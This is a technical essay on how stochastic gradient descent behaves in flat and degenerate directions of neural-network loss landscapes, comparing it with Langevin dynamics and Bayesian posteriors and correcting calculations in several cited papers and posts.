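The balance point is also not always the flattest point. For example, suppose a linear network has one standard normal input x, one hidden unit and two outputs, a₁bx and a₂bx. The first target is x plus noise of variance 0.1, and the second is pure noise of variance 0.9. The valley is a₁b = 1 and a₂ = 0, and the trace of the Hessian there is a₁² + 2b², with a minimum of 2.83. The balance condition of Ziyin and colleagues gives b² = 0.1 · a₁². The trace at the balance point is 3.79, so SGD started at the flattest point moves to a sharper one.

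This does not contradict the result about the trace, which requires C to be proportional to H. Squared error treats both outputs as equally noisy, so the Hessian doesn't reflect the difference in their noise, but the per-sample gradients do. In experiments with two-layer linear networks, Ziyin and colleagues found that SGD reached the balance point their theory predicts. Full-batch gradient descent from the same starting point ended more than ten times as far from balance.

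### Dependence on the starting point

On a bounded valley, the long-run distribution of Langevin dynamics does not depend on the starting point, but for SGD in the straight valley it depends on the starting value of v. If v starts at 2, it stays at 2, while u fluctuates around 0 with long-run variance T. Each starting value of v gives a different stationary distribution, and any mixture of these is also stationary. Barbieri and colleagues prove that at least one stationary distribution exists if the loss rises fast enough far from the origin, but they note that it may not be unique.

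This is consistent with the result of Ziyin and colleagues, whose balance points do not depend on the starting point, because their theorem concerns movement within a single symmetry set. A valley can contain many such sets, each with its own balance point, and the starting point can determine which one SGD reaches. Uniqueness also requires the noise and weight decay to have some effect along the symmetry. Multiplying v by a constant is a symmetry of the straight valley, but SGD has no noise along v there, so every value of v is a balance point.

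Where SGD ends up can also depend on where it starts if the valley changes width. If the only transverse curvature is 2 + cos v, the trace has minima at every odd multiple of π. SGD drifts to π from v = 1 and to −π from v = −1. The Langevin density is only √3 times lower at the narrowest points than at the widest, so Langevin dynamics diffuses past the narrowest points easily. For SGD, the barrier in the drift has height T, but the leaked noise has a temperature of at most order T². The crossing time is therefore exponential in a number of order 1/T, where 1/T is 2,000 in the numerical example.

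The drift also depends on how well the model fits the data. Changing the variance of the unpredictable part of the targets from 1 to s² multiplies both the SGD noise and the drift by s². With s² = 0.01, v in the two-parameter example takes 20 million steps instead of 200,000 to shrink by a factor of e. If a model fits every training point exactly, the noise is zero, and HaoChen and colleagues note that SGD then stays at the same parameter. Blanc and colleagues observed this dependence in their curve-fitting test, where five random initializations trained without label noise all reached zero training error but gave visibly different curves.

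## Nearly flat directions: how far SGD spreads and how long it takes

SGD has no noise along an exact null direction. Symmetries give a trained network some of these directions, but it has many more in which the loss curves slightly. In an image classifier with 386 parameters, Ignashin and colleagues found a largest curvature of about 6 and most of the others close to zero. SGD has a little noise along these slightly curved directions and spreads along them, but much less than a tempered posterior at the same nominal temperature. In the flattest directions, a training run ends long before SGD finishes spreading.

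Nearly flat directions can still matter to a network's predictions. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained LeNet, a small image network with about 137,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10. They removed the part of the weight vector along the 5,000 steepest directions. Test accuracy fell from 63% to 44%, still above the 10% expected from random guessing.

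### The spread after k steps

Let x be the distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature h, and suppose that C = H. One SGD step multiplies x by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²h/B. Starting from x = 0, the variance after k steps is

Var(x_k) = η/(B(2 − ηh)) · [1 − (1 − ηh)^(2k)],

which for small ηh is approximately

(η/(2B)) · [1 − exp(−2ηhk)].

At first the variance after k steps grows linearly, as η²hk/B. It reaches 86% of its final value after 1/(ηh) steps and levels off at η/(2B), the nominal temperature T. As in the two-parameter example, the final variance is the same for every positive curvature h, but it takes longer to reach as h shrinks.

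Langevin dynamics has the same pull, but its noise has variance η²/B per step in every direction. The variance of Langevin dynamics is therefore 1/h times that of SGD at every k, and it levels off at T/h, the variance of the tempered posterior. The table gives standard deviations for η = 0.01 and B = 10, which make T = 0.0005.

| Curvature h | Steps to level off, 1/(ηh) | SGD after 10,000 steps | SGD in the long run | Langevin after 10,000 steps | Tempered posterior |
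|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| 0 | never | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | limited only by the prior |

At a curvature of 0.0001, the posterior is 100 times as wide as SGD's final distribution and about 700 times as wide as SGD's spread after 10,000 steps. After the same number of steps, Langevin dynamics is also much narrower than the posterior, but it has spread 100 times as far as SGD.

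The free energy includes this extra width, so replacing a direction of curvature 1 with one of curvature 0.0001 lowers it by ½ log 10,000, or about 4.6. SGD's long-run distribution is equally wide in both directions, so its spread gives no reason to expect a matching preference for the flatter one.

The long-run column also shows a jump at h = 0. If k goes to infinity first, the variance is T for every positive h and stays at T as h goes to 0. If h goes to 0 first, the variance is 0 for every k. The two limits do not commute, and the product ηhk determines which of them describes an actual run. Over k steps, SGD behaves almost the same along a direction with curvature far below 1/(ηk) as along one with zero curvature. For 10,000 steps at η = 0.01, this threshold is 0.01. The result for exact null directions therefore describes the flattest directions of a real run better than the stationary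 distribution does.

A small spread also makes it hard for SGD to cross a ridge in a nearly flat direction. Xie and colleagues calculate the average crossing time, assuming that the noise is proportional to the absolute curvature. If the curvature has size h both at the minimum and at the top of a ridge of height ΔL, the time grows as exp(ΔL/(Th)) for SGD and as exp(ΔL/T) for Langevin dynamics. With h = 0.01 and ΔL = 0.005, these factors are e¹⁰⁰⁰ and e¹⁰.

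### Matching SGD to a posterior

When C = H, the long-run distribution of SGD near a minimum matches the density exp(−L/T) if every curvature is 1. If the curvatures share some other value h, it matches exp(−L/(Th)) instead. If the curvatures differ, no single temperature gives a match.

Some derivations ignore this condition. The tutorial *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* derives a covariance proportional to the identity and then equates the resulting distribution with exp(−L/T). Its first example is a normal distribution parameterized by its mean and the logarithm of its standard deviation, with curvatures of 1 and 2. The SGD distribution should therefore be too wide by a factor of only √2 in one direction, and the plotted distributions look alike.

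The tutorial's second example is a mixture of two normal distributions whose second component has weight a and mean b. The predicted variances along the two principal axes are 0.0040 and 0.052, but the measured variances are 0.0005 and 0.0045. The tutorial attributes this tenfold gap to the singular geometry of the model. However, its covariance formula omits the learning rate of 0.1. Including it gives 0.0004 and 0.0052, close to the measurements.

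The predicted orientation of the axes is still wrong, and SGD does not stay centred on the best-fitting parameters, a = 0.49 and b = 0.14. Its average is a = 0.31 and b = 0.20. The mean of the mixture, ab, changes only from 0.070 to 0.062, so most of this displacement is along a nearly flat direction. The displacement is consistent with the noise-driven drift that brings two multiplied weights into balance.

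Mandt and colleagues treat the match explicitly as an approximation. They take the stationary covariance Σ from the equation

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) C,

which closely predicted the measured covariance of SGD in a linear regression on wine-quality data. They then choose the learning rate that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the SGD distribution to the ordinary posterior. This divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only if they are identical. With d parameters and n data points, the best learning rate is

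η* = (2B/n) · d / tr C.

Substituting C = H into their formula gives the divergence that remains at this learning rate:

(d/2) · log(arithmetic mean of the curvatures / geometric mean of the curvatures).

If the gradient noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, the KL divergence of SGD's stationary distribution from the posterior, at the best learning rate, is zero only when all curvatures are equal. With two curvatures, 1 and 0.0001, it is 3.9 nats, and it grows without limit as the smaller curvature goes to zero. In this example, SGD's distribution is √2 times too wide in the steep direction and 71 times too narrow in the flat one. Momentum does not help, because it rescales the covariance without changing its shape.

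Mandt and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, SGD samples the exact posterior if the matrix (2B/n)·C⁻¹ replaces the learning rate. This gives a direction of curvature 0.0001 a learning rate 10,000 times that of a direction of curvature 1. C has no inverse if it has a null direction, so they assume that C has full rank and suggest adding very weak isotropic noise to guarantee it. That noise would make SGD diffuse along a valley, which plain SGD does not do.

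### Noise that falls faster than curvature

Trained networks satisfy C = H only roughly, partly because their predictions never match the fixed training labels exactly. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) also point out that C and H have different units. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies H by 10 but C by 100, so any constant of proportionality between them depends on the scale of the loss.

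They propose that C depends instead on the mean square of the per-sample Hessians, the second-derivative matrices of the loss on single data points. Their derivation pairs each example in one minibatch with a similar example of the same class in another. Let W be a layer's weights and a its input. Changing the input by a small amount Δa has the same effect on the layer's output as changing the weights by (WΔa)aᵀ/|a|². The gradients of the two paired examples therefore differ by approximately the per-sample Hessian times this weight change. Taking the covariance of these differences gives

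C ∝ E[H_p²], whereas H = E[H_p],

with H_p for the Hessian on data point p.

If no H_p has a negative eigenvalue, the noise variance along an eigenvector of H with curvature h lies between a constant times h² and another constant times h. If the variance follows a power law h^γ, then γ must be between 1 and 2, so the variance vanishes at least as fast as the curvature. The circular model discussed earlier, with H = 0 and C = 1, does not satisfy the assumption because half of its per-sample curvatures are negative.

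Zhang and colleagues fitted the exponent in single fully connected layers of about 2,500 weights in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found values from 0.96 to 1.12 for squared error and from 1.08 to 1.51 for cross-entropy. Xie and colleagues measured a correlation of up to 0.999 between C and H. This is compatible with an exponent slightly above 1, because a correlation depends mostly on the largest entries. For example, if curvatures are spread evenly between 0 and 1, h and h^1.2 have a correlation of 0.998.

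If the exponent γ is above 1, SGD spreads even less in flat directions, because the final variance becomes T·h^(γ−1). With γ = 1.5 and the same noise at h = 1, the long-run spread at h = 0.0001 falls from 0.022 to 0.0022, and the spread after 10,000 steps falls from 0.003 to 0.0003. The final variance now goes to zero with the curvature, so the order of the two limits no longer matters.

Applying the fitted law at such small curvatures is an extrapolation, because the fits used between 200 and 1,500 of the steepest directions in each layer and left out the flattest ones, where numerical estimates are unstable. The exponent also varied between layers, and the combined spectrum of several layers may not follow a single power law.

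### Measured fluctuations

Direct measurements also show that parameters fluctuate less in flatter directions. Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on MNIST. They recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). Principal component analysis gave perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the weights varied along them. The first component was mostly a steady drift. The next few dozen components contained more than 90% of the remaining variance.

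For each direction, Feng and Tu defined the flatness F as the width of the interval in which the loss stays below e times its value at the solution. The variance of the weights was approximately proportional to F⁻⁴. The curvature of the log loss is 8/F², so the variance grew roughly as the square of this curvature. In thermal equilibrium, the variance would be proportional to F², so it would be largest in the flattest directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) calls the finding counter-intuitive for this reason.

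Part of the explanation is that the weights don't have time to settle in 10 epochs. Feng and Tu note that relaxation is slow when the loss is small, so the variance depends mainly on the strength of the noise. Their theory gives a variance proportional to F⁻², which agrees with the early growth η²hk/B, since that is proportional to the curvature. If the noise falls faster than the curvature, the variance depends more steeply on F, but the exponents of 1.14 to 1.22 that Zhang and colleagues found for similar networks would give only about F⁻²·³ to F⁻²·⁴.

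Kühn and Rosenow attribute much of the disagreement to principal component analysis, which produces artefacts when the recorded path is short. They instead measured the variance along eigenvectors of the Hessian and found another reason for small fluctuations in flat directions.

Ordinary training uses every data point once per epoch, while the calculation above assumes that each batch is an independent draw. If the parameters barely move during an epoch, the batch gradients average to the full gradient and their errors add up to zero. Along a nearly flat direction, SGD therefore wanders away during the epoch and is almost back where it started at the end. With M batches per epoch and no momentum, the average variance stops growing at

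η²hM/(6B)

for curvatures below about 3/(ηM). The 2,000 data points of the numerical example make 200 batches. At h = 0.0001, the spread is then about 0.0002 however long training lasts, or about 12,000 times less than that of the posterior.

To test the theory, Kühn and Rosenow trained LeNet for 100 epochs with momentum 0.9 and recorded another 20,000 steps at a constant learning rate. They projected the weights onto the 5,000 steepest directions and subtracted a steady drift. With these settings, the crossover should occur at a curvature of about 0.43. The variance was roughly constant above that value and scaled with curvature to the power 1.08 below it, close to the predicted power of 1. Fluctuations in the loss were 62% smaller than an equal spread in all 5,000 directions would produce.

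These measurements cover 20 epochs. Kühn and Rosenow caution that the drift becomes less regular over longer periods, which could make the variance in flat directions larger than their theory predicts.

### Evidence that SGD does diffuse

Ignashin and colleagues reach a conclusion that appears to contradict all of this. In their account, nearly flat directions have no stationary distribution and SGD diffuses along valleys. Their formula for the variance after k steps along a direction with mean curvature h is

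Var(x_k) = ηc(h + ε) · [1 − (1 − 2ηh + η²q)^k] / (2h − ηq).

Here q is the mean square of the curvature on a single minibatch, and c is the factor that relates noise to curvature. With c = 1/B, q = h² and ε = 0, this is the variance derived above.

Ignashin and colleagues add the constant ε to the empirical relation between noise and curvature so that the relation can accommodate negative eigenvalues. At h = 0, the variance grows at first as cη²εk, so ε supplies all of the noise, and there is no diffusion if ε is zero. The formula therefore assumes noise at zero curvature rather than deriving it. This assumption is correct for a model like the circle, where predictions change along a flat set, but ε has to be zero along an exact null direction.

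For small positive curvatures, the disagreement is mostly about the word "diffusion". Both formulas give a variance that grows slowly, in proportion to the number of steps. Ignashin and colleagues note that the diffusion coefficient is very small, but that separate runs diverge noticeably because so many directions are nearly flat. In the numerical example, with 10,000 directions of curvature 0.0001, SGD would typically be 0.31 from its starting point after 10,000 steps, compared with about 31 for Langevin dynamics.

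Their formula also accounts for variation in curvature between minibatches, which the simpler calculation leaves out. If this variation has variance Γ, the spread stays bounded only when ηΓ < h(2 − ηh). At h = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, Γ must be below 0.02. Linear regression with normally distributed inputs easily meets this condition, because Γ is then 2h²/B, or 2 × 10⁻⁹. In a nonlinear network, the residuals contribute to the curvature on each minibatch, so Γ can stay large when h is small. The resulting growth is still slow: with Γ = 0.1, the variance would increase by a factor of e about every 125,000 steps.

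The evidence on flat directions comes from two models small enough for Ignashin and colleagues to compute the full Hessian, the 386-parameter classifier and a language model with about 960 parameters. They started 1,000 runs of the classifier from the same trained point and did the same with the language model. The variance levelled off in steep directions and kept growing in directions with near-zero or slightly negative curvature.

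So SGD does spread along directions in which the average loss is nearly flat. As in the circle model, these are not necessarily null directions of the Fisher matrix. Where the curvature is negative, the slope of the loss also amplifies any displacement. A comparison with isotropic noise at the same nominal temperature would test the thermal account more directly.

In the larger experiment, Ignashin and colleagues used SGD to train NanoGPT, a small transformer language model with 6.6 million parameters, on text from Wikipedia. They refined the result with 100 steps of full-gradient descent, then started 50 independent runs from that point at each of three learning rates (0.001, 0.005 and 0.01). The runs lasted 500 or 1,000 steps. They measured the variance along the 20 directions of highest curvature they could identify, with curvatures between 46.5 and 55.8.

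The final variance was nearly the same in all 20 directions and grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate. With c fitted at the lowest learning rate, the formula predicted the variance at the other two with a median error below 10%. At a learning rate of 0.01, the standard continuous-time approximation was about 23% too low. The experiment supports the correction for finite steps in steep directions.

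The experiment by Ignashin and colleagues provides almost no information about flat directions. The curvatures differ by a factor of only 1.2, so even a variance inversely proportional to the curvature h would have changed little across them. Ignashin and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that they could not probe the diffusive regime at this scale, because the trained point still had directions of negative curvature.

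All these runs drew their minibatches with replacement, unlike ordinary training. When Ignashin and colleagues switched the small classifier to sampling without replacement, the variance between runs fell sharply, as Kühn and Rosenow's theory suggests.

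## Directions flatter than quadratic, and the experiments on them

At some minima, the loss rises along certain directions only as the fourth power of the distance or higher. Such a direction has zero curvature and is a null direction of the Fisher matrix at the minimum, but the loss is not flat along it. Singular learning theory gives these minima the most weight. SGD behaves differently near them than near a quadratic minimum. Its noise dies out as it approaches, so it can collapse onto the minimum or stop before reaching a more degenerate one.

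### Noise proportional to the distance from the minimum

Suppose that a model predicts u²x, where the input x and the target y are again independent standard normal variables. The excess loss is ½u⁴, so the learning coefficient at u = 0 is ¼. One SGD step multiplies u by a random factor:

u_{k+1} = u_k · (1 − 2ηg), where g = u_k² · (batch mean of x²) − (batch mean of xy).

Near the minimum, g has mean u² and variance about 1/B. The noise in u is therefore proportional to u and is exactly zero at u = 0.

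A number repeatedly multiplied by random factors with mean 1 typically shrinks. For example, a gain of 10% followed by a loss of 10% leaves 99% of the original value. HaoChen and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk that starts at v = 1 and adds or subtracts ηv at each step. Rare runs with very large values keep the average of v at 1, but v goes to zero with high probability. With η = 0.1, the typical value after 1,000 steps is 0.007. A random walk with steps of constant size spreads out instead.

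In the u² model, the logarithm of u changes on average by

−2ηu² − 2η²/B

per step. The first term comes from the slope of the loss and the second from the noise. With η = 0.01 and B = 10, the slope dominates until u is about √(η/B), or 0.032, which takes about 25,000 steps from u = 1. After that, the noise alone shrinks u by a factor of e every 50,000 steps in the typical case, without limit.

Langevin dynamics does not collapse, because its noise has constant strength. Its long-run density is proportional to exp(−u⁴/(2T)), which has a width of order T^¼. At T = 0.0005, the standard deviation is 0.10. The free energy includes this width as volume, although SGD's long-run distribution has zero width.

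Once u is close to the minimum, it is unlikely to return to larger values. The noise leaves the average of u unchanged from step to step, and the slope only pulls u inwards, so the chance that u ever climbs from a small value to a larger one is at most about the small value divided by the larger one. From u = 0.0001, the chance of ever reaching 0.1 is at most about one in a thousand.

### How fast the Fisher matrix vanishes

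*Dead Directions* gives the general rate. If the excess loss grows as c·t^(2k) at distance t from the minimum, then under suitable regularity conditions the Fisher information along that direction is, to leading order,

2k²c · t^(2(k−1)).

For a quadratic minimum, k = 1 and the Fisher information stays constant. For the u² model, k = 2 and c = ½, so the Fisher information is 4u². For a sixth-order minimum, it vanishes as t⁴.

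The curvature of the loss vanishes at the same rate but with a different coefficient, 2k(2k − 1)c, which gives 6u² in the u² model. This corrects *degeneracies are sticky for sgd*, which derives that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a critical point for models of this kind. The two matrices agree exactly at a minimum, but nearby the factor between them can differ from entry to entry. For the prediction w₁w₂²x near the line w₁ = 0, the Hessian entries are 1, 2 and 1.5 times those of the Fisher matrix. The argument about vanishing noise still holds, since it depends only on the rate.

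The order k determines how SGD approaches the minimum. At distance t from the minimum, the size of a noise step is proportional to t^(k−1), so its ratio to the distance is proportional to t^(k−2). For k = 2 this ratio is constant and the collapse is exponential. For a model that predicts u³x, k = 3, so the ratio shrinks as u does, and u eventually falls only as the inverse square root of the number of steps.

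Such minima occur in ordinary networks. *Dead Directions* works through a two-layer network with a hidden unit that is not needed for the task. If the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both proportional to t, it contributes t² to the output, so the loss rises as t⁴ and the Fisher information as t². With three layers, the loss rises as t⁶ and the Fisher information as t⁴. In a numerical test on a deep linear network with k = 2, the Fisher information fell with an exponent of 1.96 ± 0.07, compared with a predicted 2.

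These exponents hold for a controlled approach to the minimum, with a model that matches the noise in the data. During training, the gradient covariance also depends on the residuals. If the targets in the u² model were exactly 0, the per-sample gradient would be 2u³x² and its variance 8u⁶. The Fisher information would still be 4u², so the SGD noise would vanish much faster than the Fisher matrix. Fitting the exponent to measured gradients would give a clean power law but imply k = 4 instead of 2.

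### Collapse onto smaller networks

In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) study the same effect in larger models. They define an invariant set as a set of parameters that SGD cannot leave once inside. One example is the set where all weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero, if the activation function is zero at zero. Another is the set where two units in the same layer have identical weights. In both sets, the network is equivalent to a smaller one.

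SGD can be drawn to such a set even when the loss pushes it away. In one dimension, with the set at u = 0, Chen and colleagues prove that the set attracts a continuous-time model of SGD if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0, where D = (η/(2B)) · C,

and that it does not if the sum is negative. The first term is the curvature of the loss and the second measures how quickly the noise grows away from the set. In the u² model the sum is 2η/B, so the minimum is always attractive.

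If the targets contain a weak signal, y = ax plus standard normal noise with a small positive a, the best parameter is u = √a, and u = 0 becomes a local maximum with curvature −2a. SGD still collapses onto u = 0 if a is below about η/B. This threshold hardly matters with η = 0.01 and B = 10, where it is 0.001, but it rises to 0.1 with η = 0.1 and B = 1. Chen and colleagues simulated an equivalent loss with two minima and found the sudden transition that the condition predicts.

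Chen and colleagues then trained two image networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with the smooth GELU activation instead of ReLU. After 100,000 steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, several layers contained large groups of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. They counted two units as identical if the distance between them was within 10% of their norms. By this count, higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units.

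Longer training at a learning rate of 0.1 also reduced the number of independent units, even after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off at about 10,000 steps. The longer training raised the test accuracy reached after the learning rate dropped to 0.01. Collapse may explain this gain, because weak features that the noise has pushed very close to zero need a long time to grow back once the noise is lower.

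The effect of batch size fits the theory less well. The condition depends on η/B, so smaller batches should act like higher learning rates, but changing the batch size altered the number of independent units in complicated ways. A higher learning rate also has effects other than stronger noise, and these experiments do not separate those effects from that of the noise. They show that trained networks gather near the predicted sets, but are weaker evidence that noise is the cause.

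Noise that vanishes near zero need not stop a network from learning. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, follow the strength w with which a network has learned one component of a linear target of strength s. For two layers, if the weights of the layers are balanced and aligned with the target, the variance of the noise in w per unit of time is

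4(η/B) · (2(s − w)² + σ²) · w²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. The noise is proportional to w near zero, as in the u² model, and peaks before the network has fully learned the component. In their experiments, SGD learned the components in the same order as gradient descent, largest first, but more slowly.

Once w reaches s, the SGD noise vanishes if the labels are noiseless and persists if they are noisy. Accordingly, Corlouer and colleagues found that the final distribution of the largest component was sharply concentrated at its target value without label noise and approximately Gaussian with label noise. The distribution with label noise resembles that of Langevin dynamics, but it contains no information about diffusion along a valley because w measures only movements that change the predictions.

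### Four toy landscapes

*degeneracies are sticky for sgd* (2024) tests SGD directly on minima of different degeneracy. All its models are trained on the same data as the u² model and predict Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two parameters, so the loss is proportional to Q² up to a constant. For four such losses, the post compares the end points of many SGD runs with the Bayesian posterior.

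The post's values for the learning coefficient λ need correcting. For a loss that behaves like w₁^(2k₁) · w₂^(2k₂), the post sets λ to the smaller of 1/k₁ and 1/k₂, which is twice the standard value. For a single quadratic direction, this gives 1 instead of ½. The factor of 2 does not affect comparisons between points, but the formula also does not apply directly at the origin of the post's two-dimensional losses, because they are not products of powers there.

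The learning coefficient λ at those origins follows from how the loss scales near them. The loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² grows as r⁶ along almost every line through the origin. Nearby parameters with loss below ε therefore extend to a radius of about ε^(1/6) and cover an area of about ε^(1/3), so λ = ⅓. For (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, the loss grows as r⁸, and the same reasoning gives λ = ¼. The table lists the corrected values, with multiplicity m = 1 unless stated otherwise.

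| Loss | Less degenerate minimum | More degenerate minimum | Result of the SGD runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | w = −w₀, λ = ½ | w = w₀, λ = ¼ | almost all crossed to w₀ |
| (w + w₀)⁴(w − w₀)⁶ | w = −w₀, λ = ¼ | w = w₀, λ = 1/6 | none crossed |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | line w₁ = 0, λ = ½ | origin, λ = ⅓ | crept towards the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | line w₁ = 0, λ = ¼ | origin, λ = ¼, m = 2 | stopped on the line |

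### Escape from a quadratic minimum, but not from a quartic one

The first experiment used w₀ = 1.8, η = 0.01 and B = 20. Each of its 10,000 runs started at a random point between the two minima and lasted 500 steps. The fraction of runs near the quadratic minimum fell exponentially, and almost all runs soon reached the quartic minimum. The posterior also concentrates at the quartic minimum, because λ is lower there.

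The agreement has little to do with volume. The loss barrier between the minima is about 24, and the nominal temperature η/(2B) is 0.00025. Langevin dynamics at this temperature would take a time of order exp(96,000) to cross the barrier.

SGD crosses because its steps are too large for the sharp minimum. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum if the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. The curvature at −w₀ is 16w₀⁴, or 168, so the product is 1.7, close to the limit. The post's formula for the gradient contains an extra factor of 2, and if the simulations used that formula, the product was 3.4. Gradient descent would then bounce around the sharp minimum even with the full data set, and its largest bounces would reach the top of the barrier.

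The post's other measurements support this explanation. Runs escaped only when the learning rate exceeded about 0.007 and w₀ exceeded about 1.6. These thresholds are close to the limit of stability, which, with the extra factor of 2, is η = 0.006 at w₀ = 1.8, or w₀ = 1.58 at η = 0.01. The escape rate depended more on the sharpness of the minimum than on the barrier height, and batch size had only a small effect. Noise-driven crossing would depend strongly on both barrier height and batch size.

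In the second one-dimensional experiment, runs that started near the quartic minimum never reached the sixth-order one, with or without momentum. The quartic minimum has no curvature, so large steps do not destabilize it. Near −w₀, the noise is proportional to the distance from the minimum, as in the u² model. With w₀ = 1, η = 0.01 and B = 20, the noise shrinks this distance by a factor of e about every 1,600 steps, so escape becomes less likely as a run continues.

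Langevin dynamics eventually leaves such a minimum. Wang and Zhu's formula covers quartic wells as well as quadratic ones, with λ = ¼ in this case. But for w₀ = 1 the barrier height is 0.61 and the crossing time is of order exp(2,400). Neither SGD nor Langevin dynamics would cross the barrier in any realistic run, so the absence of escapes does not distinguish them, though it does show that SGD differs from the posterior, which moves to the sixth-order minimum as the amount of data grows.

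SGD still ended at the more degenerate minimum more often. The post attributes this to that minimum's wider basin, which contains more of the starting points. The top of the barrier is at −w₀/5, so if runs start uniformly between the minima, 60% of them start on the side of the sixth-order minimum. A preference for degenerate solutions can therefore come from the initialization, without diffusion.

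### Why SGD creeps along one line and stops on the other

The two-dimensional experiments have no barriers. Both losses are zero along the whole line w₁ = 0, and the experiments test whether SGD moves along it to the origin. The post reports 1,000 trajectories of 5,000 steps on each loss, and gives η = 0.01 and B = 20 for the second.

With the loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², the prediction close to the line is approximately w₁w₂²x. The line is a quadratic valley with transverse curvature w₂⁴, and the noise across it causes the usual drift,

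dw₂ = −2Tw₂³ dt,

which increases 1/w₂² by 2η²/B per step. After k steps, w₂ is therefore roughly √(B/(2η²k)) and shrinks only as the inverse square root of the step count.

With η = 0.01 and B = 20, a run that starts at w₂ = 1 is still at 0.98 after 5,000 steps, or at 0.91 if the gradient includes the extra factor of 2. Without that factor, it reaches 0.5 after 300,000 steps and 0.1 after about 10 million. This matches the post's observation that the runs move towards the origin, slow down substantially as they approach it and do not reach it. The post's plotted paths zigzag across the line, as the calculation requires.

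Like SGD, Langevin dynamics moves towards the origin, but its drift, −2T/w₂, gets stronger as it approaches, as in Larsson's worked example. SGD instead slows down near the origin, where the volume is largest. At the same nominal temperature, Langevin dynamics takes about 200,000 steps on average to get from w₂ = 1 to the vicinity of the origin, while SGD reaches only w₂ = 0.58 in the same number of steps.

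With the loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, the prediction near the line is approximately w₁²w₂²x. Both components of every per-sample gradient are zero on the line itself, so a run that starts there never moves. Close to the line, one SGD step is

w₁ → w₁ · (1 − 2ηw₂²g),

w₂ → w₂ · (1 − 2ηw₁²g),

with the same random g in both equations. The first equation is the u² model again, so w₁ collapses to zero. As it does, the factor w₁² in the second equation switches off both the drift and the noise in w₂.

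The total movement of w₂ is therefore finite. To first order in η, each step leaves w₂² − w₁² unchanged, whatever the value of g. If a run starts at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 1, w₂ must end near √(1 − 0.01), or 0.995, and second-order terms typically add about another 0.001 to the movement. In the post's runs, the distance from the origin stayed constant. The post suggests that runs slightly off the line might reach the origin after many more steps, but the calculation makes this very unlikely, because further steps only bring w₁ closer to zero.

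The posterior in this case favours the origin, but less than the post implies. The learning coefficient is ¼ both at the origin and on the line, not higher at the origin as the post states, apparently meaning that the origin is more degenerate. Only the multiplicity differs, so the posterior concentrates at a logarithmic rate. On the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the half with |w₂| > ½ contains 36% of the posterior for 5,000 data points and 26% for 5 million. For the loss with w₁² in place of w₁⁴, the shares are 17% and 5%.

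### What toy landscapes can test

None of the four experiments shows SGD failing to reach a part of a connected valley where the learning coefficient is lower. A model that predicts u²v³x would show this. The line u = 0 has λ = ¼ and meets the line v = 0, where λ = 1/6. SGD that starts near u = 0 and v = 1 collapses onto the line u = 0 and stays near v = 1, for the same reason as in the last experiment. Of the parameters in the unit square with excess loss below 1/5,000, only 22% have |v| > ½, and this falls to 10% for a tolerance of 1/5,000,000.

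The post lists several limits of its models: they have one or two parameters, are linear in the data, and use artificial data. It also notes that training of large language models usually stops before convergence, at points that are more like saddles than minima.

Whether SGD gets stuck depends most on the number of parameters. SGD stopped on the line because the loss had no curvature in any direction there. A network with thousands of parameters almost always has some positively curved directions, and if its targets are unpredictable, the noise in those directions persists. Where their curvature changes along a valley, the noise causes drift, as in the experiment where SGD moved slowly towards the origin. A higher-order direction can then collapse while the network keeps moving along the valley.

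## Claims that SGD is nearly Bayesian all the same

Several lines of work conclude that SGD comes close to Bayesian sampling even in models with flat valleys. The behaviour they attribute to SGD is a known property of Langevin dynamics. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that a process sampling the posterior ends in each minimum with probability proportional to that minimum's evidence, which is the integral of the posterior over the surrounding basin. SGD has no noise along a valley floor, so it would have to produce this weighting some other way.

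### Brownian motion on the minimum-loss set

The most intuitive account, which its author calls hand-waving, treats late training as Brownian motion. Once the training loss is near its minimum, differences between batches only move the network among equally good solutions. If the set of solutions crosses itself, a random walker near the crossing is more likely to step towards it than away, so the walk should favour these singular points.

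A random walk on a graph makes the claim exact. Suppose two loops of N points share one point. In the long run, the walker visits each point in proportion to its number of neighbours, so it visits the crossing twice as often as any other point, or 1/N of the time. That is 10% for N = 10 but 0.1% for N = 1,000, and the preference disappears in the continuous limit. In that limit, only the extra width of the low-loss region around the crossing still matters, and Larsson's theory describes its effect on Langevin dynamics. Both the walk and Larsson's theory need noise along the floor, and SGD has no noise there.

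*my impression of singular learning theory* reaches a similar conclusion from a formula. The post asserts, as a basic fact about Langevin dynamics, that SGD has a stationary distribution proportional to exp(−βL) for some constant β. The probability of a function is then proportional to this factor times the number of parameter settings that produce it. When a reader asked for the derivation, the author pointed to the standard result for Langevin dynamics and conceded that a rigorous derivation for SGD is difficult because the noise may be stronger in some places than in others. The author expected this variation to have a negligible effect.

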